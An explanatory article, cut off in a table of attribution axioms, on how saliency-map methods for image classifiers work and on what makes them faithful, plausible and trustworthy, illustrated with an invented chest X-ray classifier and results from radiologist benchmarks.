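# What makes a saliency map trustworthy to users and auditors

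## Saliency maps and the questions they answer

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image mattered to a classifier's output. Software usually overlays the scores on the image, with the parts that mattered more in red. An attribution method is the procedure that takes a model and an input and returns the map. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often produce conflicting maps for the same prediction, partly because they compute different quantities. A reader who doesn't know which quantity a map shows can't know what the red means.

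An image classifier is a function. It takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and returns a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ on a fixed list. Training sets the function's internal weights from labelled examples. A last step called softmax usually turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

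In an invented example, a hospital uses a classifier to label chest X-rays as pneumonia, fluid around the lung, or no finding. One patient's film has a pale patch low in the right lung and, in a corner, the small metal letter that this hospital's technicians put on every film. The raw scores for the three classes are 3, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The doctor reads "pneumonia, 84 per cent" and wants to know whether the patch or the letter produced it. The letter is a possible shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. If this hospital contributed mostly pneumonia cases to the training set, the letter alone was a good predictor there. Real datasets contain similar shortcuts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes one in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the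 label.

A saliency map also depends on whether it is computed from a class's raw score or its probability. Suppose someone covers a region that supports only the fluid class, and that class's raw score drops from 1 to 0. The probability of pneumonia then rises from 84 to 91 per cent, although its raw score is unchanged. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw scores for this reason when generating pictures typical of a class, and they also used raw scores for their saliency maps.

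### Gradients, and sums of gradients

Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ is an obvious measure of how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the score at that image:

$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

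For a colour image, the map uses the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map, using the same routine that computes slopes during training. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. That change could raise or lower the score, because the formula discards the sign.

Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, keeps the sign. For a linear model it equals $w_i x_i$, the amount the pixel adds to the sum. For a deep network the formula is the same, but the slopes hold only near the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines two other common variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps to remove speckle. Guided Backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the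 network's ReLU units, where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

The trouble with a slope at a single point is saturation. A score may climb steeply as a feature appears and then level off, so that at the finished image the slope is zero even though the feature did a great deal to get the score where it is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, responded with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image:

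$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral in integrated gradients to within 5 per cent. A developer can check the approximation by adding up the scores, which should equal $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

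The Integrated Gradients paper recommends a black baseline for images because black signifies the absence of objects. The method multiplies each pixel's score by $(x_i - x'_i)$, the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so a pixel that is already black scores zero however the model uses it. On an X-ray, air is black. A collapsed lung shows up as a dark region without the usual lung markings, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would leave most of that region blank. A radiologist therefore has good reason to ask "Compared to what?", which is how Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the choice of baseline in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

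### Grad-CAM

Many of the smooth, blob-like maps come from Grad-CAM. Its target is the convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the one before. Each filter $k$ in the last such layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of numbers for where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at this grid. They average the slopes over its $Z$ cells to get one weight per filter, and then add up the weighted grids:

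$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measures 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Interpolation stretches the grid to the size of the image, which produces the smooth edges. On the X-ray, the doctor could use a Grad-CAM map to see whether the lung patch or the corner letter mattered, but not whether the edge of the patch or the rib crossing it did.

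### Masking the image and fitting a simpler model

Masking methods require only running the network, whereas the methods described so far require access to its internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used an early version, covering portions of the image and observing the classifier's output.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once, at random. They draw $N$ masks $M^1, \dots, M^N$, multiply the image by each one pixel by pixel, record the class score, and average the masks with the scores as weights:

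$$R_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(M_i) \cdot N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot M^n)\, M^n_i$$

RISE normally uses the class probability as the classifier's score. To make each mask, it starts with a small grid of cells, keeps each cell with probability $p$, then smoothly enlarges the grid and shifts it by a random amount. Masks that switched single pixels on and off would need far more samples and could disturb the classifier in strange ways. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if one ignores the smoothing, a pixel's score is the mean prediction over all masks that keep it. In one demonstration, a standard network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues guess that the training data contained few black sheep.

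LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the classifier near one image with a linear model simple enough to read. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and looks for the linear model $g$ that best reproduces the classifier's outputs:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(S_c(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

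Each $z$ is a partly greyed image, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches were kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for images closer to the original, and $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the map. LIME cannot explain some predictions because it describes images only by which patches are present. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

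SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players. Write $v(T)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $T$ are known. Feature $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d - |T| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big)$$

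where $N$ is now the set of all $d$ features. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so for images practitioners have to approximate. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one picks a particular weighting $\pi$ and drops the penalty $\Omega$. LIME's own default weighting does not.

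### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and adds one extra token that the classifier uses to predict the classes. In every layer, each token takes in a mixture of the others, weighted by attention weights. The model already computes these weights, so they are easy to display as a map.

The temptation has known costs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with that importance. By then every token has absorbed content from every other, so attention to a token is no longer attention to the word at its position. Their remedy, attention rollout, multiplies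 the attention matrices of all layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\, W^{(l)} + 0.5\, I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$W^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its attention heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which copies each token forward unchanged. The map is the row of the product for the classification token. For the verb task, the correlation rose to 0.71. On a second text model, trained to judge sentiment, both raw attention and rollout correlated very weakly with the input gradients (0.09 and 0.13), so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks, let alone to images.

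Rollout contains no class score at all. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring one in. They pass a quantity called relevance backward from the chosen class through every layer, in such a way that its total stays constant, and they combine the relevance $R^{(l)}$ that arrives at each attention matrix with the slope of the class score there:

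$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla W^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\big)^+$$

$\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over attention heads, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the map, as in rollout. The change addresses a problem with plain attention maps, which is that a token can receive a lot of attention and still not matter to the final class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, also raises this problem.

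### One function, several correct maps

With two features instead of fifty thousand, the differences are small enough to do by hand. Let $x_1$ be the density of the pale patch in the lung and $x_2$ the brightness of the metal letter, and let the pneumonia score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The first part, which comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises with the patch's density $x_1$ until $x_1 = 1$ and then stays flat. The patient's film has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so $f = 1.5$. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, where $f = 0$.

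At $(2, 1)$ the function is flat in $x_1$ and has slope 0.5 in $x_2$, so the gradient is $(0, 0.5)$. A gradient map would colour only the metal letter, not the lung. Gradient times input is also $(0, 0.5)$, since $0 \times 2 = 0$ and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

Integrated Gradients follows the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. The slope for $x_1$ is 1 in the first half of the line, where $x_1$ is below 1, and 0 in the second half. It averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. For $x_2$ the slope is 0.5 throughout and the distance is 1, which gives 0.5. The result is $(1, 0.5)$, which adds up to the full 1.5 and gives the lung patch twice the weight of the letter.

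Removing a feature means setting it to zero and running the function again. Removing the patch lowers the output by 1, to $f(0, 1) = 0.5$, and removing the letter lowers it by 0.5, to $f(2, 0) = 1$.

A doctor with the first map might well conclude that the model relies on the hospital's mark, and a doctor with the second that it relies mostly on the lung. Neither map is wrong. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to this film, and making the patch slightly paler or denser would have no effect. Integrated Gradients measures what contributed to the score relative to an empty film. Removal measures the effect of taking the patch away entirely. Thinning the patch from 2 to 1 leaves $f$ at 1.5, so a method that blurs regions instead of blacking them out could make the patch look irrelevant.

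Integrated Gradients and removal agree in this example only because the two features contribute separately. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a function whose inputs do not contribute separately, at the point $(1, 3)$, again with a baseline of zero. It behaves like a model that needs two signs together and is limited by the weaker one.

| Method | $f$ at (2, 1) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | What the number means |
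|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | effect of a tiny change |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | share of the rise from the baseline, along a straight line |
| Removal of one feature | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | drop when the feature alone disappears |
| Shapley value | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | average addition over all orders of arrival |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | (1.25, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | average score while the feature is visible |

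For the minimum, removing either feature eliminates the whole score, so the removal values add up to twice the score. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the bottleneck feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". In the RISE row, a third feature that $f$ ignored would score 0.75, the average over all masks, so only differences between regions of a RISE map are informative.

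### Which class, and as opposed to what

A saliency map can also be class-specific, meaning it changes with the class being explained, or class-agnostic, meaning it is the same for every class. Rollout is class-agnostic by construction, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats it as an estimate of how much each patch feeds into the classification token, regardless of which class the model predicts.

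Other methods include the class in their formula but in practice produce similar maps for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Guided Backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical, while the Grad-CAM maps mark the cat and the dog respectively. Chefer and colleagues make the same criticism of gradient methods in general, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Anyone with access to the software can check for this problem in their own case by generating a second map for a class the model did not predict. If the maps for "no finding" and "pneumonia" highlight the same lung patch, the highlighting is no reason to believe the patch counted as evidence for pneumonia.

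*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026) classifies the questions a saliency map can answer along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why dog?") or contrastive ("why dog and not cat?"). The granularity is either a single class, such as husky, or a group of classes, such as all dogs. Most existing methods are pointwise and single-class, regardless of the question the user wants answered. Fur texture, for example, might separate a husky from a Shih-tzu but be useless for separating dogs from cats.

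To move a method to another corner, Elisha and colleagues leave its machinery alone and change the score it explains:

| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | $S_{\text{husky}}$ |
| Why husky and not Shih-tzu? | $S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{Shih-tzu}}$ |
| Why dog? | sum of $S_c$ over all dog classes |
| Why husky and not another dog? | $S_{\text{husky}}$ minus the sum over the other dog classes |
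| Why dog and not cat? | sum over dog classes minus sum over cat classes |

For Grad-CAM, they also drop the final ReLU, because evidence against a class is informative in a comparison. The contrastive map is then the first class's map minus the second's, so evidence that supports both classes equally cancels out. In the X-ray case, a pale haze may raise the scores for both pneumonia and fluid. The haze would dominate a map of "why pneumonia?" but fade from a map of "why pneumonia and not fluid?", which is quite possibly the doctor's question.

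Adding up the probabilities of the dog classes gives the model's probability of "dog", but adding up raw scores can give misleading results. If a feature raises the raw scores of ten dog classes, including husky, by one point each, it should cancel out in "why husky and not another dog?". Subtracting the sum of the other nine scores instead gives it a contribution of $1 - 9 = -8$. Elisha and colleagues use probabilities in their evaluation but raw scores in their worked version of Grad-CAM, where averaging over the other classes would be safer.

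The scheme was evaluated by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels and observing the outputs. No human subjects took part, despite the words "human aligned" in the paper's subtitle. People plausibly come to a map with contrastive questions, but this experiment did not test that assumption.

### Who reads the map

The researchers who developed these methods had several kinds of map reader in mind, and mostly assumed what those readers want instead of asking them. The clinician is a user, someone who acts on a single prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They expected specialists to use the maps to decide borderline grades, and to learn where the model is weak so they could compensate for it. To do this, a clinician needs to know what drove the score for a particular image, probably in comparison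 with the diagnosis they were leaning towards.

The affected person is also a user, with less training and more at stake. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) imagine ten AI doctors who diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy. They think most people would first want someone to point out the cancer in the scan. A saliency map shows where the model's score came from, which matches the location of the disease only if the model works as hoped. Elisha and colleagues suggest, as a topic for future work, that clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of an organ and patients at the level of a lesion, though the reverse seems equally plausible.

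Developers want to find faults they can repair, so they welcome an ugly or surprising map as much as a sensible one. When Sundararajan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on a chemistry model, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the network's architecture.

An auditor, meaning a person outside the development team who must judge whether a model is fit for use, is concerned with the model and only indirectly with any one image. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Their example is a text classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers; 99 per cent of the training examples with that word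 were in the atheism class. To help people judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing a set of explanations chosen to be representative. For the chest X-ray model, an auditor would want maps from many patients and more than one hospital, especially from films where the metal letter is missing or belongs to somebody else.

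## Trust, trustworthiness and plausibility

Doctors and auditors look at saliency maps to decide how far to trust a model. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme in 2016 that made explainable AI a research field in its own right. DARPA named users' trust as the programme's central objective, but more trust isn't always better.

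*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people use or ignore automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a system and still not rely on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on.

Both too much and too little trust do damage. When an automatic navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If a classifier is right half the time,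 a doctor who half-trusts every output has well-calibrated trust but no resolution. Showing a saliency map with each prediction is meant to help the doctor learn which predictions to believe.

Trust can also match a system's abilities by luck, so Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, require a causal link between the two. In their account, a person trusts a model to do something specific, such as diagnose correctly or not discriminate by race. They call this a contract, and a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that damaging the model would lower the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who is impressed by a polished interface. This user may well be right about the model, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces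 and good models, but would still trust the model if someone broke it.

The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model worse (or replace it with a perfect one), and measure trust again. For the chest X-ray classifier, an experimenter could swap in a version that relies only on the hospital's metal letter. If the maps still colour the lung and the doctors still trust the predictions, the doctors' trust was unwarranted even when the classifier was good.

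Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as a record of correct diagnoses on representative cases. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, which the user must understand correctly and which must match what the user already considers good reasoning. Saliency maps are an attempt to provide intrinsic trust, but a patient who doesn't know where pneumonia appears on an X-ray can't get it from a map, however clear.

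### Good maps of bad models

Suppose the classifier relies on the metal letter. A map that colours the letter is then a good explanation of a bad model. If the map colours the lung instead, it is a bad explanation and may lead the doctor to trust the model.

| | Classifier relies on the lung patch | Classifier relies on the metal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows what the classifier uses | Lung coloured; doctor trusts a sound model | Letter coloured; doctor distrusts a bad model |
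| Map shows something else | Letter coloured; doctor rejects a sound model | Lung coloured; doctor trusts a bad model |

Jacovi and colleagues would count the top right cell as a success, because they want explanations to increase distrust in a model that can't fulfil its contract. A coloured lung appears in two opposite corners of the table, and the doctor can't tell from the screen which case applies.

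How much a coloured lung should reassure the doctor depends on two probabilities. Let $a$ be the chance that the attribution method colours the lung when the classifier relies on the lung, and $b$ the chance that it does so when the classifier relies on the letter. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{relies on lung} \mid \text{lung coloured})}{P(\text{relies on letter} \mid \text{lung coloured})} = \frac{P(\text{relies on lung})}{P(\text{relies on letter})} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

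Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor is initially 70 per cent confident that the classifier relies on the lung. If a first method has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a coloured lung raises that confidence to 95 per cent. If a second has $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.8$, a coloured lung raises it only to 73 per cent. Yet the second method colours the lung in about 90 per cent of cases overall and the first in only 66 per cent, so anyone who ranked methods by how sensible their maps look would pick the second.

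### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For images, plausibility usually means agreement with what an expert expects. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, calls a saliency map for pneumonia plausible if it highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would look for the disease.

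An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They also conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can't judge whether a map is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they wouldn't need the map. Expert annotations don't help either, because they record what a model should rely on, while a faithful map must also explain the model's mistakes. So asking radiologists to rate maps, or comparing maps with outlines they have drawn, measures plausibility.

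A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. People explain things for several reasons, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, and an explanation that aims only to persuade serves the person who gives it.

### Scoring maps against an expert's outline

Researchers mostly use two scores for plausibility. Overlap starts by applying a threshold to the map, which leaves a highlighted region $H$. If the expert's outline encloses the region $G$, then

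$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions don't overlap. The other score, the hit rate (also known as the pointing game), is the share of outlines that contain the map's highest-scoring pixel. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains that the hit rate ignores the size and shape of the highlighted region, while IoU penalises a map that is too diffuse.

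Overlap depends on the threshold as well as the map. If the highlighted region is $\rho$ times as large as the outlined one, IoU can't exceed $1/\rho$, wherever the region is placed. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) found that at a common threshold, boxes from class activation mapping, which Grad-CAM generalises, had a median area 5.9 times that of the radiologist's box. A box of that size can reach an IoU of at most 0.17. *MedicalPatchNet* instead uses a separate threshold for each disease, chosen to maximise overlap on a validation set.

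### Seven methods against radiologists

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues (2022) published the best-known comparison between saliency maps and radiologists. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, they tested seven widely used attribution methods on 10 findings common on chest X-rays, including lung lesions, fluid around the lung and enlarged heart structures. The findings also included support devices, which are not a disease.

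The design includes a human benchmark. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses the dataset, two board-certified radiologists outlined the findings as the reference, and three other radiologists then annotated them separately. Because experts don't draw identical outlines, scoring the second group against the first shows how well a map could reasonably do. For the hit rate, the three radiologists each marked the point they considered most representative of the finding. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford Hospital.

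All seven methods localised the findings significantly worse than the radiologists did (Elangovan and Ting, 2026, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*), and the gap varied with the disease. Ridley reports in a trade-press article, *Solving the 'black box'*, that the researchers concluded saliency maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

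Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured the gap for different classifiers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer and ran Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the same benchmark. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 89 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the peak of the convolutional network's map and 38 per cent for the transformer's. Results also differed greatly between findings. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96 per cent of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5 per cent of the time on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi.

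The radiologists' outlines are uncertain too. Qiu compared the two groups of radiologists in the Saporta benchmark and found that, although both had received the same instructions, the second group's outlines typically covered only 68 per cent of the area the first group had marked. Even experts therefore cannot achieve an IoU of 1.

Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, found that saliency maps from eight attribution methods located abnormalities less well than networks trained specifically for localisation. They recommend a detection or segmentation model when the goal is simply to find the abnormality.

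### Why neither a low nor a high score settles the matter

When a map misses the radiologist's outline, the map may misrepresent a sound model, or the model may be relying on the wrong part of the image. These two cases are the cells of the table in which the letter is coloured. The map may also measure something other than what the radiologist had in mind, as the gradient map did for the two-feature pneumonia score.

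The transformer's 38 per cent is a real example of this ambiguity, since the transformer may rely on the wrong parts of the X-ray or Grad-CAM may suit it badly. Chapagai and colleagues suspect Grad-CAM, because of how the three methods compared when they measured how strongly each one's maps concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, the LIME and SHAP scores correlated fairly well with each other (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62) but hardly at all with the Grad-CAM scores (0.08 to 0.22). That is a reason to distrust the Grad-CAM maps, but it does not prove that the transformer relies on the right parts of the X-ray. Testing that requires changing the image, for example by covering the letter, and measuring the effect on the class score.

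High scores are ambiguous too, partly because organs appear in similar places from one image to the next. Qiu moved the box that each map produced, without resizing it, to other positions such as the centre of the image or a random point. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position met the loosest criterion every time. Averaged over eight findings, Grad-CAM's boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.1 in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the best of the repositioned boxes. Much of the score therefore arises because a large box in the middle of a chest X-ray tends to overlap a finding. Radiologists outperformed the repositioned boxes on more of the findings than the maps did.

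Qiu also built a map without using the classifier. It compares each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and marks whatever is unusual. This map reached the same IoU threshold in 50 per cent of cases, against 48 per cent for class activation mapping. It can't explain the classifier, because it would look the same for any other classifier, including one that uses only the metal letter. Multiplying it by a map from the classifier raised the figure to 60 per cent, the best of the methods compared. The information from outside the classifier made the combined map more plausible but less faithful than either class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, as Qiu found by covering patches of the image and watching the classifier's output.

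### What plausibility is good for

Clinicians still need maps that they can check against the anatomy they know. For Lago and colleagues, one benefit of explanations is that doctors can compare the reasoning behind an output with their own clinical judgement. Even a perfectly faithful map would be of little use to a doctor if it consisted of thousands of scattered pixels. Implausible maps can also be useful, since a developer who sees the metal letter highlighted knows what to cover up and test next.

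Plausibility could even help people who know nothing about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose map highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map is unrelated to the classifier's reasoning, but it would help people make better decisions, because they would believe the sensible-looking maps. This works only if plausible maps tend to accompany correct predictions.

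Chapagai and colleagues tested whether they do, using 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured plausibility as the share of the map's total score inside the chest, divided by the share of the image occupied by the chest. This measure is cruder than overlap with an outline, but it needs no radiologist, so a hospital could compute it for every new patient. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the classifiers' positive findings were wrong, so there were plenty of errors to catch.

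The table below shows how often a randomly chosen correct report from the convolutional network scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 50 per cent.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the chest, adjusted for area | 48% | 49% | 62% |
| The model's own confidence | 65% | 61% | 69% |

For the transformer, the plausibility measure stayed between 52 and 54 per cent everywhere except Hanoi, and even there confidence did better. Keeping only the half of the reports with the most plausible maps reduced the share of wrong reports from 57 to 50 per cent, while keeping the most confident half reduced it to 42 per cent. The researchers had calibrated an error detector at the training hospital, and adding plausibility to it made it worse in Hanoi because the relation between plausibility and correctness had reversed.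 They attribute much of the reversal to differences in which findings the model reported at each hospital.

Their explanation for the weak result is that a confident false alarm, like a real finding, comes from strong evidence in the chest. A model can base its prediction on the lung and still be wrong about what is there. The study doesn't show that experts would learn nothing from the maps, because it had no human readers and a radiologist may notice more than whether the colour is inside the chest.

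### Agreement with experts as a training goal

Some researchers want models to agree with experts by design. Qiu describes CLARiTy, a chest X-ray method that penalises a spatial mask during training for departing from known anatomy. Jacovi and colleagues similarly suggest writing down what users consider trustworthy reasoning and building models that conform to it. This makes sense as a goal for the model, because a classifier that stops using the metal letter moves from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

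A plausible map isn't necessarily evidence of success. Suppose a developer adds a penalty for any colour the map places outside the lungs. Training can reduce the penalty by making the classifier ignore the letter, or by changing the map while the classifier still uses the letter. The second outcome is a real possibility. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), whom Jacovi and Goldberg cite, trained text models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different attention maps.

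The penalty raises both probabilities, $a$ and $b$, so the doctor learns less from a coloured lung than before. The developer has to look for evidence other than what the penalty acted on directly, such as how the classifier performs on the same X-rays with the letter painted out.

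## What faithfulness to the model means

Suppose the developer paints out the metal letter and the pneumonia score doesn't change. The letter could still matter on other films, because the classifier may report pneumonia whenever either the pale patch or the letter is present. On this patient's film the patch is enough, so erasing the letter changes nothing, but on a healthy patient's film the letter alone would cause a false alarm. Whether a map that colours the letter is faithful to this classifier depends on what it means for a model to use part of an image.

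### What counts as use

Under one definition, local sensitivity, the classifier uses a pixel if slightly changing that pixel would change the class score. The gradient is necessarily faithful in this sense because it measures that sensitivity.

A second definition is contribution relative to a baseline, where the method divides the score difference between the image and a baseline image among the features. The division depends on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature half of the difference. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it gives all of it to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the same in both inputs.

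The third definition concerns whole regions. Let $x_{-R}$ be the image with region $R$ removed, and $x_R$ the image with everything except $R$ removed. The region is necessary if $S_c(x_{-R})$ is much lower than $S_c(x)$, and sufficient if $S_c(x_R)$ is about as high as $S_c(x)$. A region can be either one without the other:

| | Classifier needs the patch or the letter | Classifier needs the patch and the letter |
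|---|---|---|
| Cover only the letter | score stays high | score collapses |
| Show only the letter | score stays high | score collapses |
| The letter is | sufficient, not necessary | necessary, not sufficient |

Both classifiers use the letter, but an auditor who tests only by covering it would miss this in the first classifier, and one who tests only by showing it would miss this in the second.

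Afroogh and colleagues object to any definition that counts a feature as important because omitting it makes the model perform worse. Such a definition would include suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the diagnosis but help the model use features that do. Suppose the brightness of the lung, $x_1$, depends on both disease and how strongly the technician exposed the film, while the brightness of an empty corner, $x_2$, depends on exposure alone. A model whose score is $x_1 - x_2$ cancels out the effect of exposure. The score is as sensitive to the corner as to the lung, even though the corner alone carries no information about disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that assign importance to such features, and treats this as a defect.

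The saliency map is faithful when it highlights the corner of the image, because the model does use the corner. The danger is that a doctor takes the colour to mean "sign of disease", which is a claim about patients rather than the model.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the image. An axiom is a property that a method must have for every model, so we can use a proof to settle whether the method has it. Here, $\phi_i(f, x)$ is the score that a method gives feature $i$ when it explains the function $f$ at the input $x$ with baseline $x'$.

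| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | $\sum_i \phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Sensitivity (a) | if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $\phi_i(f, x) \neq 0$ |
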